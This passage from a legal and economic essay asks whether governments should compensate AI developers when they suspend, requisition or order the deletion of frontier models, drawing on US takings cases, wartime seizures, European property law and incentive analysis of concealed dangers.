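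The FRONTIER Act makes section 8 the only route for orders based on imminent catastrophic risk. If an official restricted a model outside that section, the developer could more easily get a court to overturn the order, but might find it harder to get paid for the time it was in force. The official would have defied an explicit instruction from Congress, and under *Darby* that probably means the government owes no compensation. The drafters may not have intended this result, and Congress could fix it by adding a sentence that provides for payment in such cases.

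### An 18-day suspension, a string of orders and a deletion

If a model sells well for a year before a better one replaces it, an 18-day suspension removes about 5 percent of that time. The model regains most of its value when the suspension ends, as the land around Lake Tahoe did after the 32-month moratorium. The government has not taken possession of the model, and it cites public safety as its reason for the suspension. A developer would need very unusual facts to win, and its chance is probably below one in twenty. Its strongest case would be that an agency had run the model for its own purposes without paying while denying it to everyone else. That would look like an appropriation and could support a claim for the value of the use. If the agency had paid the ordinary customer fees, it would not have taken anything.

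**Repeated orders.** Under the FRONTIER Act, one 45-day provisional order and four 90-day final orders would total 405 days. A model with a one-year commercial life would be obsolete before the last order expired. The developer would ask the court to treat the orders as one restriction and would quote the warning in *Tahoe-Sierra* about moratoria of more than a year. It could also rely on *First English* (1987), in which the Supreme Court held that once a rule has taken property, the government must pay for the time the rule was in force, even if it later repeals the rule.

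The government would answer that the Secretary had made a fresh finding of danger each time, and that the developer had kept its weights and could use what it had learned to build a safer successor. It would also measure the loss against the value of the whole company. This case is the hardest of the three to predict. The developer is still more likely to lose, at odds of perhaps three to one, but much depends on the evidence behind the renewals. The claim would look much like Allied-General's if each finding rested on new tests, but a court might well rule for the developer if the Secretary had reissued the same weakly supported finding four times against one company.

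A developer that won a takings claim would still not recover all its losses. Just compensation is normally the market value of what the government took, and in a 1925 case the Supreme Court refused to add the loss of a business to the price of the land it stood on. For a temporary taking, compensation is usually something like a fair rent, which lawyers would dispute for years if the property were a frontier model that nobody was allowed to use.

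**A permanent ban with deletion of the weights.** The cases on bump stocks suggest that the developer would not easily win compensation, even though the loss of the model is total and irreversible. Bump stocks let a semiautomatic rifle fire almost as fast as a machine gun. In 2018 the firearms bureau classified them as machine guns, so owners had to destroy them or hand them in. Owners and dealers claimed compensation and lost in *McCutchen v. United States* and the Federal Circuit's *Modern Sportsman, LLC v. United States*. The court reasoned that machine guns had been illegal since before anyone bought these devices, and that buyers took the risk of how the bureau would interpret the ban. The Federal Circuit rejected another such claim in *Doe v. Trump* (2022). In 2024 the Supreme Court decided that bump stocks were not machine guns. Owners who had obeyed the rule had therefore given up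 lawful property, and the courts had already refused to compensate them.

An older case also favours the government. In *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), the Supreme Court let Virginia cut down ornamental cedars that carried a disease of apple trees, without paying the owners for the cedars' value. An AI developer could reply that no earlier statute banned frontier models, so it never took the risk that the bump-stock owners took. The government would point out that deletion leaves the developer with its code, data and know-how, which it could use to train another model unless the ban covered that too.

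The outcome would depend mainly on the evidence of danger. If independent testers had shown that the model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, the developer would almost certainly lose. If the evidence was as disputed as it was in June, the developer's chances might be close to even, though no precedent is close enough to support much confidence. But if the government kept a working copy for itself before ordering the deletion, it would have acquired the developer's property, as in *Horne*, and should expect to pay.

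### How European law treats the same loss

European property law reaches similar results through a more open-ended balancing test. The European Convention on Human Rights distinguishes between depriving people of their possessions and controlling how they use them. A state that deprives an owner of property must normally pay an amount reasonably related to its value. When the state only controls use, courts ask whether it struck a fair balance between the owner's interests and the public's, and compensation is one factor among several. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights draws the same distinction. A European Commission request to withdraw a model under the AI Act would most likely be treated as a control of use, so the provider could not rely on being paid.

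Governments do not always have to compensate owners, even when they order property destroyed. In *Booker Aquaculture* (2003), Scottish fish farmers had to destroy stock because of infectious disease and received no compensation. The EU's Court of Justice found this compatible with the right to property. The measures were urgent and protected the whole industry, the farmers could keep using their farms, and disease was a commercial risk of the business they had chosen.

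National law is sometimes more generous. In *La Fleurette* (1938), France's highest administrative court compensated a company after a statute protecting dairy producers banned its cream substitute. The product was harmless, and nothing showed that Parliament had meant the company to bear the cost alone. A developer whose model was suspended by mistake might cite that case, but it would have to explain why a law meant to prevent catastrophes should be treated like one meant to protect dairy producers from competition.

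## What governments paid for in wartime

In the two world wars, the American and British governments seized, closed and destroyed private businesses on a far larger scale than any peacetime regulator has, and the owners' lawsuits went on for decades. The governments generally had to pay when they took property to use it, but seldom when they only ordered the owner to stop using it. Almost all the rules for calculating payment come from cases where the government used the property, so they help an AI developer only if a court first accepts that the government took its model.

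### A coal mine seized and a gold mine closed

In the spring of 1943 American coal miners were threatening a nationwide strike. On 1 May President Roosevelt ordered the Secretary of the Interior to take possession of the affected mines and keep them running. Mine managers had to act as the government's agents, fly the American flag and put up placards reading "United States Property". The Pewee Coal Company of Tennessee got its mine back on 12 October and sued for $36,128.96, its operating loss while the government was in charge.

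All nine justices of the U.S. Supreme Court agreed in *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951) that the government had taken Pewee's coal mine, but they split over how much it owed. The lower court had awarded only $2,241.26, mainly for extra holiday allowances and refunded charges that a wartime labour board had directed, and Pewee had not appealed for the rest of its losses. Four justices voted to uphold the award on the ground that whoever runs a business should bear its losses, even if the owner would have lost more without the seizure. Justice Reed supplied the fifth vote on the narrower ground that the government should cover only losses it had caused, since otherwise it could never afford to take over a failing railroad. The four dissenters would have awarded nothing, because Pewee had not claimed rent for the mine or shown that the seizure left it worse off.

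The company therefore recovered about 6 percent of its loss. Even so, Time magazine said the decision exposed the government to claims worth millions of dollars, because Washington had often granted workers at seized mines and railroads pay rises that the owners had refused.

The War Production Board had treated the gold mines differently. By 1942 copper mines were severely short of skilled workers, and gold mines employed the only large group still available. On 8 October the Board issued Order L-208, which classed gold mining as nonessential. Operators had seven days to stop breaking new ore and 60 days to stop everything except upkeep. The Board exempted small mines and heard appeals from owners facing exceptional hardship. Owners kept their machinery, though from November they needed permission to sell it. The order stayed in force until 30 June 1945.

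Six mining companies won compensation in the Court of Claims, but the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the award in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958). Justice Burton wrote for the majority that the government had not occupied or used the mines and had no need for the gold. It wanted gold mining to stop consuming equipment and labour, and it hoped that owners would sell their machines and miners would move to copper. Fewer miners moved than the government had hoped, but Burton considered the Board's decision a reasoned one. He cited *Mugler*, the Kansas brewery case, for the rule that losing the most profitable use of property does not necessarily entitle an owner to compensation. He added that temporary economic restrictions were insignificant compared with "the widespread uncompensated loss of life" in war.

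Justice Harlan dissented. The lower court had found that the main reason for the order was to move miners, and the government admitted that it had no power to transfer civilian workers. In Harlan's view, it had got round that limit by closing the mines. He reasoned that the closure gave the government everything it wanted from the mines and left the owners in the same position as if soldiers had occupied the sites and kept them idle. He thought it absurd that payment should depend on whether officials had planted a flag. He also distinguished wartime price and rent controls, which affected people nationwide, from an order aimed at a small group of businesses.

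Harlan's argument fits a suspended model well, because the government wants the model to be idle. But gold was harmless, and the mine owners suffered so that other people could have copper, whereas a developer under suspension owns the thing that officials believe is dangerous. If the evidence of danger is good, the developer has a weaker claim than the mine owners, who lost their case. The two claims look much more alike if that evidence is poor.

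An even closer parallel involves no dangerous model. A government short of computing power could order companies to stop commercial training runs, hoping that the chips and engineers would move to defence projects. Under *Central Eureka*, it would probably owe nothing as long as it left the chips with their owners. However, the majority relied heavily on the demands of total war, and a peacetime government could not rely on them.

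The mine owners had also sought compensation from Congress, but bills to provide it failed repeatedly from 1945 onwards. In 1952 Congress gave them an extra year to sue for losses "incurred allegedly because of" the order, without stating whether the government accepted liability. Justice Frankfurter, the other dissenter, wanted the lower court to decide what Congress had meant before anyone reached the constitutional question. The majority, ruling almost 16 years after the Board closed the mines, held that the statute only lifted the time limit. It noted that the government put its potential liability at $30 million to $60 million, and doubted that Congress would have conceded such a sum without any opposition.

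### Property destroyed to keep it from an enemy

Oil companies owned large storage terminals in Manila when Japan attacked the Philippines in December 1941. The US Army requisitioned most of their fuel. On Christmas Day it informed the companies by letter that it was requisitioning the terminals too. Caltex insisted on a receipt and was given one written in pencil. Army engineers finished demolishing the terminals at 5:40 p.m. on 31 December, as Japanese troops were entering the city.

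After the war the government paid for the fuel and vehicles that the Army had used or destroyed, but not for the terminals. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the refusal in *United States v. Caltex (Philippines), Inc.* (1952). Chief Justice Vinson gave little weight to the word "requisitioned", because in practice the order had only told the companies to leave premises that the Army was about to demolish. He relied on an old principle that authorities may pull down a few buildings to stop a fire without paying for them. In a footnote, he described how the Lord Mayor of London in 1666 would not order the demolition of forty wooden houses for fear of being sued, after which half the city burned.

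Justices Douglas and Black dissented. Douglas wrote that the terminals were not a nuisance and that the Army had destroyed them to win the war, just as it had used food and supplies. He wanted the public to bear the cost whenever the government decides that someone's property is essential to the war effort and takes it for the common good.

An order to delete a model's weights because a foreign intelligence service was about to steal them would be close to these facts. The model might be safe in its developer's hands, as the terminals were in Caltex's. *Caltex* would help the government if the theft was imminent, but much less if officials feared that somebody might steal the weights within a year, because they would then have time to consider better security and the comparison with a spreading fire would no longer be convincing.

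### The customers of a requisitioned supplier

Omnia Commercial Company had a contract to buy steel plate from a Pittsburgh manufacturer at less than the market price. In October 1917, before the first delivery, the government requisitioned the manufacturer's entire output for 1918. It told the manufacturer not to honour the contract and threatened to take over the plant if it tried. Omnia put its loss at $990,000.

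In *Omnia Commercial Company, Inc., v. United States* (1923), the U.S. Supreme Court accepted that the contract was property but awarded Omnia nothing, because the government had taken the steel and not Omnia's right to buy it. The government owed the manufacturer just compensation for the steel, whatever price Omnia had negotiated. The contract came to an end, but the Court held that "Frustration and appropriation are essentially different things." Justice Sutherland also had a practical worry that, on Omnia's theory, the government would have owed money on an "appalling number" of contracts, since it had taken over railroads, shipyards and telephone lines during the war.

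A customer can win if the government takes over its place in the contract. In *Brooks-Scanlon Corp. v. United States*, decided a year after *Omnia*, the wartime Fleet Corporation had taken a half-built ship from a shipyard. It also took the benefit of the buyer's payments, plans and inspections, so it got the ship early and for well below the going rate. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the corporation had taken the buyer's contract rights.

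Suppose a hospital has a three-year contract for access to a frontier model at $2 million a year. Defence agencies start competing for the same computing capacity, and the market price rises to $5 million. The contract now saves the hospital $3 million a year. If the government requisitions the developer's whole capacity, the hospital loses that saving and, under *Omnia*, has no claim against the government. Its loss grows as government demand pushes up the market price. The hospital would have a case only if an agency took over its contract and began buying access at $2 million.

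### Rent, goodwill and the price of a tugboat

In November 1942 the government took possession of the Kimball Laundry in Omaha, and the Army used it to wash soldiers' clothes until March 1946. Most of the 180 employees stayed on. The company had no other plant, so it stopped serving the public and its customers went elsewhere. A jury awarded the company rent of $70,000 a year, a total of $252,000, plus $45,776 for damage beyond normal wear.

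In *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949), the laundry wanted compensation based on how much the plant's sale value had fallen between the taking and the return. The U.S. Supreme Court instead based it on the rent the parties would have agreed to in a free bargain. Justice Frankfurter pointed out that a plant might hold its sale price while its owner was locked out for years, and under the laundry's measure the owner would then receive nothing.

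The Court also held, by five votes to four, that the government must pay for the temporary loss of the laundry's customer lists and goodwill if the company could prove their value. An owner who sells a plant for good can usually move the business to another site. Kimball had to wait, because the Army might return the plant at any time and the company could hardly run two laundries at a profit. The dissenters objected that the Army had no use for the customers and had never served them. Frankfurter, writing for the majority, followed an earlier opinion by Justice Holmes and measured compensation by the owner's loss, not the government's gain.

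One method the Court suggested was to look for profits higher than the physical assets alone would explain. Kimball had earned an average of $39,375 a year. If investors in such a plant would accept a 6 percent return (the Court left the figure open), a plant worth $455,000, one government expert's valuation, should earn $27,300 a year. The remaining $12,075 a year, or about $40,000 over the whole occupation before discounting, would be evidence of goodwill. At the laundry's own valuation of $650,000, only $375 a year would remain, so its high valuation of the plant weakened its claim for goodwill.

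A developer would be better placed than the laundry in one way, because most of a successful model's value comes from its earnings rather than the servers it runs on. But the Court capped payment for goodwill at the value of controlling it temporarily. If customers moved to a competitor during a six-month occupation and never came back, the developer would probably bear much of the later loss.

The Court was equally cautious about prices that the government itself had driven up. In March 1942 a man named Cors bought an old steam tug from the Coast Guard for $2,875 and spent $5,700 on repairs, doing much of the work himself. Seven months later the government requisitioned it to heat fuel oil for warships and offered him $9,000. The statute let him accept 75 percent of the offer at once and sue for the balance, which he did. The Court of Claims put the tug's market value at $15,500. The government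 conceded $10,500 and argued that the other $5,000 came from its own need for ships.

In *United States v. Cors* (1949), the U.S. Supreme Court accepted by five votes to four that compensation for a seized vessel should exclude any rise in its price caused by the government's need for that kind of vessel, its earlier seizures of similar ones, or buyers' expectation of more seizures. But growth in harbour traffic during the war had also raised prices, and the lower court had not separated that effect from the government's, so the Supreme Court sent the case back for further findings.

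Frankfurter, dissenting this time, doubted that anyone could separate them. When the government takes the first tugs from a harbour, he argued, it pays a price that its own demand hasn't affected. The remaining tugs then cost more because private operators are short of boats, and those operators would pay the higher price even if the government never took another. He saw no reason to treat that increase differently from one caused by a growing private company.

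The same thing could happen with frontier models. If the government requisitioned two of the three best models, banks and software firms would bid up the price of the third. If the government then took that one too, a court applying *Cors* would have to estimate how much of the rise the earlier takings caused and deduct it from the compensation, although any private buyer would have had to pay the full price.

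*Kimball* and *Cors* leave a developer with little of the extra value that a model gains because the state wants it. Suppose ordinary customers would pay $1 million a day for access to a whole model, and intelligence agencies bid the price up to $1.6 million. The model might be worth $10 million a day to those agencies because it finds flaws in a rival's software. Under *Kimball*, the $10 million is irrelevant, and under *Cors*, a court would exclude whatever part of the extra $600,000 it could trace to the agencies' demand. The developer could expect about $1 million a day. It would keep the increase if the agencies bought access voluntarily instead of taking it. If they ordered the model off and took nothing, *Central Eureka* suggests the developer would get nothing, however valuable the model had become.

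### How Britain cancelled a right to payment

During the First World War, the British government took over De Keyser's Royal Hotel in London for military staff. The Crown argued that its prerogative, the powers it holds without any Act of Parliament, allowed it to occupy the building without a legal duty to pay. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, rejected this argument in 1920. A statute already allowed such takings and required compensation, so the Crown could not avoid paying by using the prerogative instead.

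At the start of the Second World War, the UK Parliament provided for compensation when the Crown took possession of land or requisitioned goods under its emergency powers. It did not settle what the Crown owed when it destroyed property abroad under the royal prerogative. In 1942 a British commander had the Burmah Oil Company's installations near Rangoon destroyed the day before Japanese troops occupied the city. The facts were nearly the same as in Manila ten weeks earlier, but in 1964 the House of Lords reached the opposite conclusion in *Burmah Oil Company (Burma Trading) Limited v Lord Advocate*. It held that the Crown had to pay for property destroyed in this way under the prerogative, although not for damage done in the course of battle.

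Thirteen months later the UK Parliament's *War Damage Act 1965* abolished the common-law right to compensation for property that the Crown lawfully damaged or destroyed, "whether before or after the passing of this Act", during a war or in contemplation of one. Another subsection, since repealed, required courts to dismiss claims that were already under way. Burmah Oil had established that the government owed it money, but the Act ended its claim before any court had fixed the amount.

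British law thus ended up close to *Caltex*, with the state paying for property it uses but not for property it destroys to keep it from an enemy. An American owner with a valid Fifth Amendment claim is safer than Burmah Oil was, because Congress cannot repeal the Constitution by ordinary statute. If a developer in Britain had a right to payment that rested only on a court's reading of the common law, Parliament might remove it once the amount owed became large.

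### The Defense Production Act

The main American statute for directing private industry towards defence is the Defense Production Act of 1950. It originally let the President requisition property in return for just compensation, but that power ended in 1953. Most of its remaining powers are temporary and lapse unless Congress renews them.

The best-known power in the Defense Production Act lets the government require a company to accept a defence order and fill it ahead of others. The government pays for what it gets, but under the Commerce Department's rules the supplier may not charge more for a priority order than for a comparable ordinary one. The supplier may refuse an order if the buyer will not meet its regular payment terms or wants something it does not supply. The Act also authorises purchases, loans and purchase commitments to expand production.

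Other customers may have to wait or go without, and the Act protects a supplier from liability to them if it was complying with an order. This protection does not include reimbursement by the government. Chemical companies sought reimbursement after settling veterans' claims over Agent Orange, a herbicide they had made under compulsory orders. In *Hercules, Inc. v. United States* (1996), the Supreme Court held that the Act gave the companies a defence to such claims but no right to recover the money from the government.

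The President can also allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. This power comes from the wartime priorities law behind the gold mine order. The Act does not compensate companies that lose business because of an allocation. It is doubtful that the power would support an order to suspend an AI model, because officials would have to explain how switching the model off allocates something that defence needs. They could do that more easily for scarce chips than for a model they considered dangerous.

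In February 2026, the Pentagon threatened to use the Act against Anthropic for nearly the opposite purpose. It wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but the company insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, complained that officials were threatening both to label the company a security risk and to treat its model as essential to national security. The Pentagon carried out the first threat, designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

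If the government had invoked the Act, the two sides would first have disputed whether Anthropic already supplied a Claude without those restrictions. If the government had won that argument, it would presumably have paid roughly the normal price of access. Anthropic's real objection was to the uses, and compensation law does not pay for objections of that kind. *Kimball* limits payment to value that an owner could transfer to someone else. It excludes the owner's personal attachment to the property, a loss the Court regarded as part of the burden of citizenship.

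### Which mine a suspended model resembles

During most of the June suspension, Anthropic was in much the same position as the gold mine owners. It kept its property, the government did not run the models, and the order was meant to stop people using them. Anthropic's loss was also far shorter, lasting 18 days compared with more than two and a half years for the mine owners.

The comparison became weaker in the last week, when federal agencies and selected companies regained access to Mythos 5. Burton had relied on the government having no need for the gold. A government that keeps using a model cannot claim that it has no need for it. But a paying agency is still only a customer, whereas officials in *Pewee* ran the business through managers who had become their agents. The relevant evidence would be who gave the operating orders, who decided which customers to serve, and who kept the revenue.

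The case would be harder if the government banned sales to anyone but itself, because it could then offer a very low price. Under *Cors*, an owner cannot profit when the government's demand raises the price. By the same logic, a court that found a taking should ignore a fall in price caused by the government's own ban and estimate what customers would have paid without it.

How much the developer receives depends on how the government uses the model. Suppose the government bars the public for 18 days from using the model that rents for $1 million a day. If the model stands idle, the developer probably receives nothing. If one agency remains a paying customer at $50,000 a day, the developer receives $900,000. If the agency takes control of the whole service, *Kimball* points towards $18 million, less any running costs the developer no longer has to meet. The public loses the same access in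 each case, so a government that wants to save money has a reason to leave the model idle even when it could safely use it.

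## The arguments for paying in advance

The main objection to paying is that a government can usually restrict a dangerous model without compensating the developer. An American court would probably award nothing for a short suspension on safety grounds, and courts in the wartime cases also denied compensation to owners whose property merely stood idle. A government that pays anyway must want something that an order can't provide. This could be the developer's cooperation, early warning of danger, speed, legal certainty or less political opposition.

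Officials can get some cooperation just by seeming ready to use their powers. An executive order of 2 June 2026 had disclaimed any mandatory licensing or preclearance of new AI models. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the directive against Anthropic ten days later showed developers that the government's programme was less voluntary than it seemed. OpenAI previewed its next model, GPT-5.6, two weeks after the directive. It released the model only to approved customers after a government request, according to *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* by Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion LegalTech. Neither account mentions a payment, but this kind of cooperation covers only what officials know to ask for.

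The June shutdown was also fast. The directive reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m., and the company announced the same day that it was removing access for everyone, according to the statement reproduced in *Anthropic Calls U.S. Order to Suspend Access to Fable 5* (2026). Advance payment could not have made the shutdown much faster, but paying beforehand for a nationality check might have let Anthropic cut off fewer users.

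Congress could provide legal certainty for less money by passing a statute that defines when and for how long officials may restrict a model. A contract might provide that certainty sooner, but only for the developers that signed it.

Compensation can also reduce political opposition. Kaplow's *Transition Policy* (2003) gives the example of taxi owners who paid a lot for their licences and fight deregulation unless they are compensated. He warns that money can just as easily buy off opponents of a bad reform, and that companies will lobby harder for privileges if they expect compensation when the privileges end. Congress once paid the makers of banned pesticides, but AI developers have not publicly opposed a power to restrict, so there is less opposition to buy off.

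The best reason for a government to pay is to get early warning, which is hard to obtain by order or statute. Supporters of compensation also argue from fairness, official restraint and investment, and these arguments would matter even if the government learned nothing from the bargain.

### Public burdens and private dangers

The usual statement of the fairness argument comes from *Armstrong v. United States* (1960). Suppliers of materials for Navy boats held liens on the unfinished hulls to secure payment. When the shipbuilder defaulted, the government took the hulls, and the liens became worthless. The Supreme Court held that the government owed the suppliers compensation, because the Fifth Amendment is meant to stop it from "forcing some people alone to bear public burdens" that the whole public should share. If a developer loses $180 million in an 18-day suspension that protects everyone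 in the United States, sharing the loss would cost each resident about 50 cents.

The legal scholar Frank Michelman gave the idea a utilitarian form in 1967. *Uncompensated Takings*, an article in the Texas Law Review, explains that he used the term "demoralisation costs" for the distress of owners who lose property without payment and the worry of others who fear the same treatment. He argued that the government should pay when these costs exceed the cost of running a compensation system.

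R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation* quotes two critics of the June directive, Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, who expect unexplained orders to make companies delay new models. Their prediction fits this account, but they complain mainly that companies cannot tell when or why the government will use its power, which they compare to a sword hanging over every laboratory. Compensation would not answer that complaint. Michelman's test also implies, as he partly accepted, that a government could sometimes avoid demoralisation costs by keeping its treatment of an owner quiet. That is a serious weakness when orders concern classified capabilities, because officials might well keep those orders secret.

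The opposing view is that nobody deserves payment for not endangering other people. A driver whose brakes fail an inspection can't charge the town for bus fares. *Uncompensated Takings* defends compensation for ordinary takings on the ground that the public is like a buyer. A shopper who takes milk without paying wrongs the shopkeeper even if a bystander covers the price, and likewise the community that benefits from taking property should be the one to pay for it. This reasoning is much harder to apply when the government only stops a model from hurting people, because the public was already entitled not to be hurt.

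Supporters of payment can reply that some suspended models will be harmless. Suppose officials suspend ten models on thin evidence and only one turns out to be dangerous. The other nine developers endangered nobody and lost income to a precaution taken for the public's benefit. They resemble the Navy's suppliers more than the driver with bad brakes. But they chose to sell products whose safety nobody could yet establish, and some could have resolved the doubt earlier with better tests.

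Fairness therefore supports paying developers that tested properly and whose models later prove safe enough to have stayed available. The parties could agree in advance on the amount, the examiner and the deadline. They would also have to decide whether the developer gets paid if the examiner can't reach a conclusion, which may be the most common result. Fairness gives little support to a premium for every developer, including one whose model everybody agrees is dangerous.

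### Making officials count the cost

An agency that bears none of the losses it causes may ignore them. Economists call this fiscal illusion, and the standard remedy is to make the agency pay for those losses. An official whose agency had to pay $180 million for an 18-day suspension would presumably examine the evidence more carefully before ordering one.

Kaplow considers this argument incomplete, because an agency doesn't collect the benefits of its actions either. Suppose an official believes there is a 1 percent chance that a model will contribute to $50 billion of damage, and that a suspension would remove the risk. The expected damage is $500 million, so the suspension is worth its $180 million cost. If the chance is only 0.1 percent, the expected damage is $50 million and the suspension isn't worth it. Having to pay the developer would discourage necessary restrictions as well as careless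 ones, because the agency receives no revenue from preventing a disaster.

Levinson (2000) raises a more basic difficulty in *Making Government Pay*, which is that governments respond to political incentives rather than market ones. An official who leaves a model running before a catastrophe can expect to lose her job, and that may matter much more to her than $180 million of public money. Restricting an unpopular company may even win votes. The United States normally pays takings judgments from a standing Treasury fund, so the agency that gave the order may bear none of the cost.

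Some evidence suggests that the amount of compensation governments must pay affects their decisions. Kaplow cites a 1979 study by Cordes and Weisbrod, who found that federal highway money tended to shift towards states with lower compensation requirements. Serkin (2006) argues that local governments are so averse to risk that the prospect of a large takings judgment may deter them too much, and he would reduce the awards. But a federal department acting on national security would probably care less about the money than a town council would.

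Payment could still restrain officials through politics. If every suspension produced a visible item in the department's own budget, members of Congress would ask about it. That would require an exercise payment, because once the government has paid the year's premium, using the right costs it nothing more. A buyer that mainly wants to act quickly would therefore prefer a large premium and a small exercise payment, while a legislature that mainly wants to restrain officials would prefer the reverse.

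Legislatures also have cheaper ways to prevent abuse. They can require time limits and fresh findings, as the FRONTIER Act does, or write rules that cover every developer. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* says that limits on how companies use their computing power would apply to all of them equally, so a government could not use the limits to punish a company it disliked, and that case-by-case risk assessments would be easier to misuse. These protections seem more dependable than requiring the government to pay, because the Treasury can easily afford it.

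### Who should carry the risk of a ban

Lawrence Blume and Daniel Rubinfeld argued in 1984 that compensation for takings is a form of insurance. Taxpayers fund it, and owners whose property is taken collect. The argument depends on the lack of private insurance. Shavell (2024) notes that Blume and Rubinfeld found no private insurance against takings, and that Masur and Nash later observed the same for legal change in general. An investor who can't insure against a ban may avoid a project that would have been worthwhile on average.

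The main case against this view is Kaplow's *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions* (1986), which treats a change in the law as a business risk like any other. Nobody compensates a developer when a competitor releases a better model, and that risk makes developers plan more carefully. In a later restatement, Kaplow compares government relief to free flood insurance, which leads people to build too much on land that floods.

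*Uncompensated Takings* illustrates the problem using the example of a landowner who makes an improvement. Its figures, multiplied by 100,000, could describe a large training run. The run costs $400 million and produces a model worth $500 million, but there is a 50 percent chance that the government will ban the model as soon as it is finished. The run's expected value is therefore $250 million, which is $150 million less than its cost, so a developer that bears its own risk will not start it. If the government promises to pay $500 million in the event of a ban, the developer gets $500 million either way, so it goes ahead and taxpayers cover an avoidable loss.

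This reasoning holds even if the ban would be a mistake. Kaplow accepts that the threat of banning a useful product does harm, because companies make less of it in the years before the ban. But money spent on equipment that a mistaken ban will leave idle is still wasted. In the example, the harmless model would sit unused after the ban whether or not the developer was paid, and only a better decision by the government would bring it back.

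He also points out that large companies with many shareholders need little insurance, because each shareholder can spread the risk by holding other investments. This applies to most outside investors in a frontier developer. It applies less to founders and employees whose wealth is tied up in one company, and hardly at all to a small customer like Legion LegalTech that has built its business on one model. So the insurance argument supports payments to customers more than payments to developers, although customers have the weaker legal claim under *Omnia*, the steel contract case.

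Economists have not fully accepted Kaplow's position against relief. Masur and Nash (2010) report in *The Institutional Dynamics of Transition Relief* that the field now recognises some settings where relief is appropriate. In *Government Relief for Risk Associated with Government Action*, Kaplow answered one common objection by showing in a model that relief is inefficient even when private insurance makes people less careful. But such a model can't show that private insurance will be available. Developers might add that society gains more from a good AI model than its maker earns, so the market invests too little. That may be true, but it is a reason to subsidise useful AI models directly, because compensation for bans would pay most to the developers most likely to face one.

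Anthropic's own warning about investment concerned the government's standard for recalling models. It said in June that if the government recalled every model with a comparably narrow jailbreak, new deployments across the industry would essentially stop. Publishing a sensible standard would remove most of that fear without paying developers.

### What forest owners did to avoid an unpaid restriction

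Kaplow exempts land that shelters endangered species from his argument. An owner who expects a restriction without compensation can clear the forest first, leaving the government nothing to protect. An AI developer can similarly avoid producing the evidence that would justify a restriction, although the danger would remain. The best-known study of forest owners therefore helps us judge whether developers would hide what they know.

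In *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act*, Lueck and Michael (2003) studied the red-cockaded woodpecker in North Carolina. The bird usually nests in pines more than 70 years old and can feed in pines as young as 30. Guidelines from 1985 required a private owner to protect between 60 and 300 acres for each colony, and the Act provided no compensation. Published estimates of the lost timber income ranged from $30,000 to $200,000 per colony. An owner who had suitable trees but no birds was free to cut the trees.

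A landowner gains by cutting trees early if g × d × L is greater than C, where g is the chance that woodpeckers settle on the land, d is the chance that officials detect them, L is the income lost to the restriction, and C is the cost of cutting the trees too early. With a 20 percent chance of birds, certain detection and a loss of $100,000, the owner gains if cutting early costs less than $20,000. Full compensation would reduce L to zero and remove the incentive to cut early.

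Lueck and Michael tested this on 1,199 private plots that the US Forest Service surveyed in 1984–85 and again in 1989–90. Owners cut 385 of them in that period. For each plot, the two economists counted the known woodpecker colonies within 5, 10 and 15 miles, and they controlled for the age, species and value of the trees, the quality of the site and the type of owner.

Lueck and Michael estimated that a 50-year-old stand had a 44.1 percent chance of harvest with no colonies within 15 miles, 44.3 percent with seven, and 50.9 percent with 171, the average for the part of the state with the most birds. Moving from seven colonies to 171 also lowered the average age at harvest by about 3.3 years. They think a few owners probably cut decades early while most changed nothing. They put the total loss at between 5,000 and 15,000 acres of mature pine, enough in ideal conditions for 25 to 76 colonies.

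The effect is moderate. It was statistically significant at 10 and 15 miles but not at 5, perhaps because some of the closest plots were already restricted and their owners could not cut them. Lueck and Michael could not tell whether the Act destroyed more habitat than it saved. Zhang's *Endangered Species and Timber Harvesting* also found that owners near woodpecker habitat were especially likely to cut their timber and to clear-cut it. Michael's *Preemptive Habitat Destruction and the Endangered Species Act* (1998) found this response among industrial forest owners but not among other private owners.

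Early cutting seems to have faded when the rules became milder. Lueck and Michael (2004) found little evidence of it in the 1990s. A 1992 federal draft had roughly halved the acreage an owner had to protect, and a programme called Safe Harbor began in 1995. An owner who joins agrees to maintain the number of woodpeckers already on the land. If more arrive, the owner may remove the trees those birds use after giving officials 60 days to try to move the birds, according to News From The States. The timing doesn't prove that Safe Harbor caused the decline, but it suggests that a believable promise about future restrictions can partly substitute for compensation.

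### Paying a developer to look for danger

An owner can also protect himself by never finding out what lives on his land. *When the Truth Hurts* (1998), by Stephen Polasky and Holly Doremus, analyses species policy under incomplete information, and Lueck and Michael list it among the works that trace these incentives to the lack of compensation. An owner who can only lose money from a survey has every reason to refuse it, but paying him for what the biologists find gives him a reason to allow it.

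The same calculation can be made for an AI developer. Suppose it discovers a dangerous capability that nobody outside the company knows about. If it tells the government, it faces a suspension that costs $180 million. If it stays silent, there is a 20 percent chance that outsiders will find the capability and the same suspension will follow, so silence costs $36 million on average. A payment of $144 million would make the two choices equal, provided the government owes it only when the developer reports first. If the government owed the money regardless of who found the danger, it would have to pay the full $180 million to remove the advantage of silence.

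A fine could achieve the same result at no cost to the taxpayer. With a $720 million penalty for concealment, a developer that stayed silent would face a 20 percent chance of losing $900 million, which is again an expected loss of $180 million. But the government can't punish a developer for concealing the result of a test it never ran, and officials may not know enough to order the right test. Payment has its clearest advantage in these cases, although rewarding dangerous findings could also make developers less careful when building the model.

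Like forest owners, developers know more than the regulator, can act before it does, and could find a restriction very expensive. They also have lawyers and financial planners, so if Michael was right about industrial owners, they should respond to the incentive at least as strongly.

The differences mostly weaken the comparison. Unlike a woodpecker, a dangerous model can harm its owner, by injuring customers, prompting lawsuits and ruining the developer's reputation. Thousands of people owned North Carolina's pine forests, but only a handful of companies build frontier models, and employees and outside researchers watch them closely. Forest owners escaped the rule by destroying what it was meant to protect, but a developer that fears a ban can escape it by making its model safer, which is what the government wants. The fear of an unpaid ban does damage only when avoiding evidence of danger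 costs the developer less than removing the danger.

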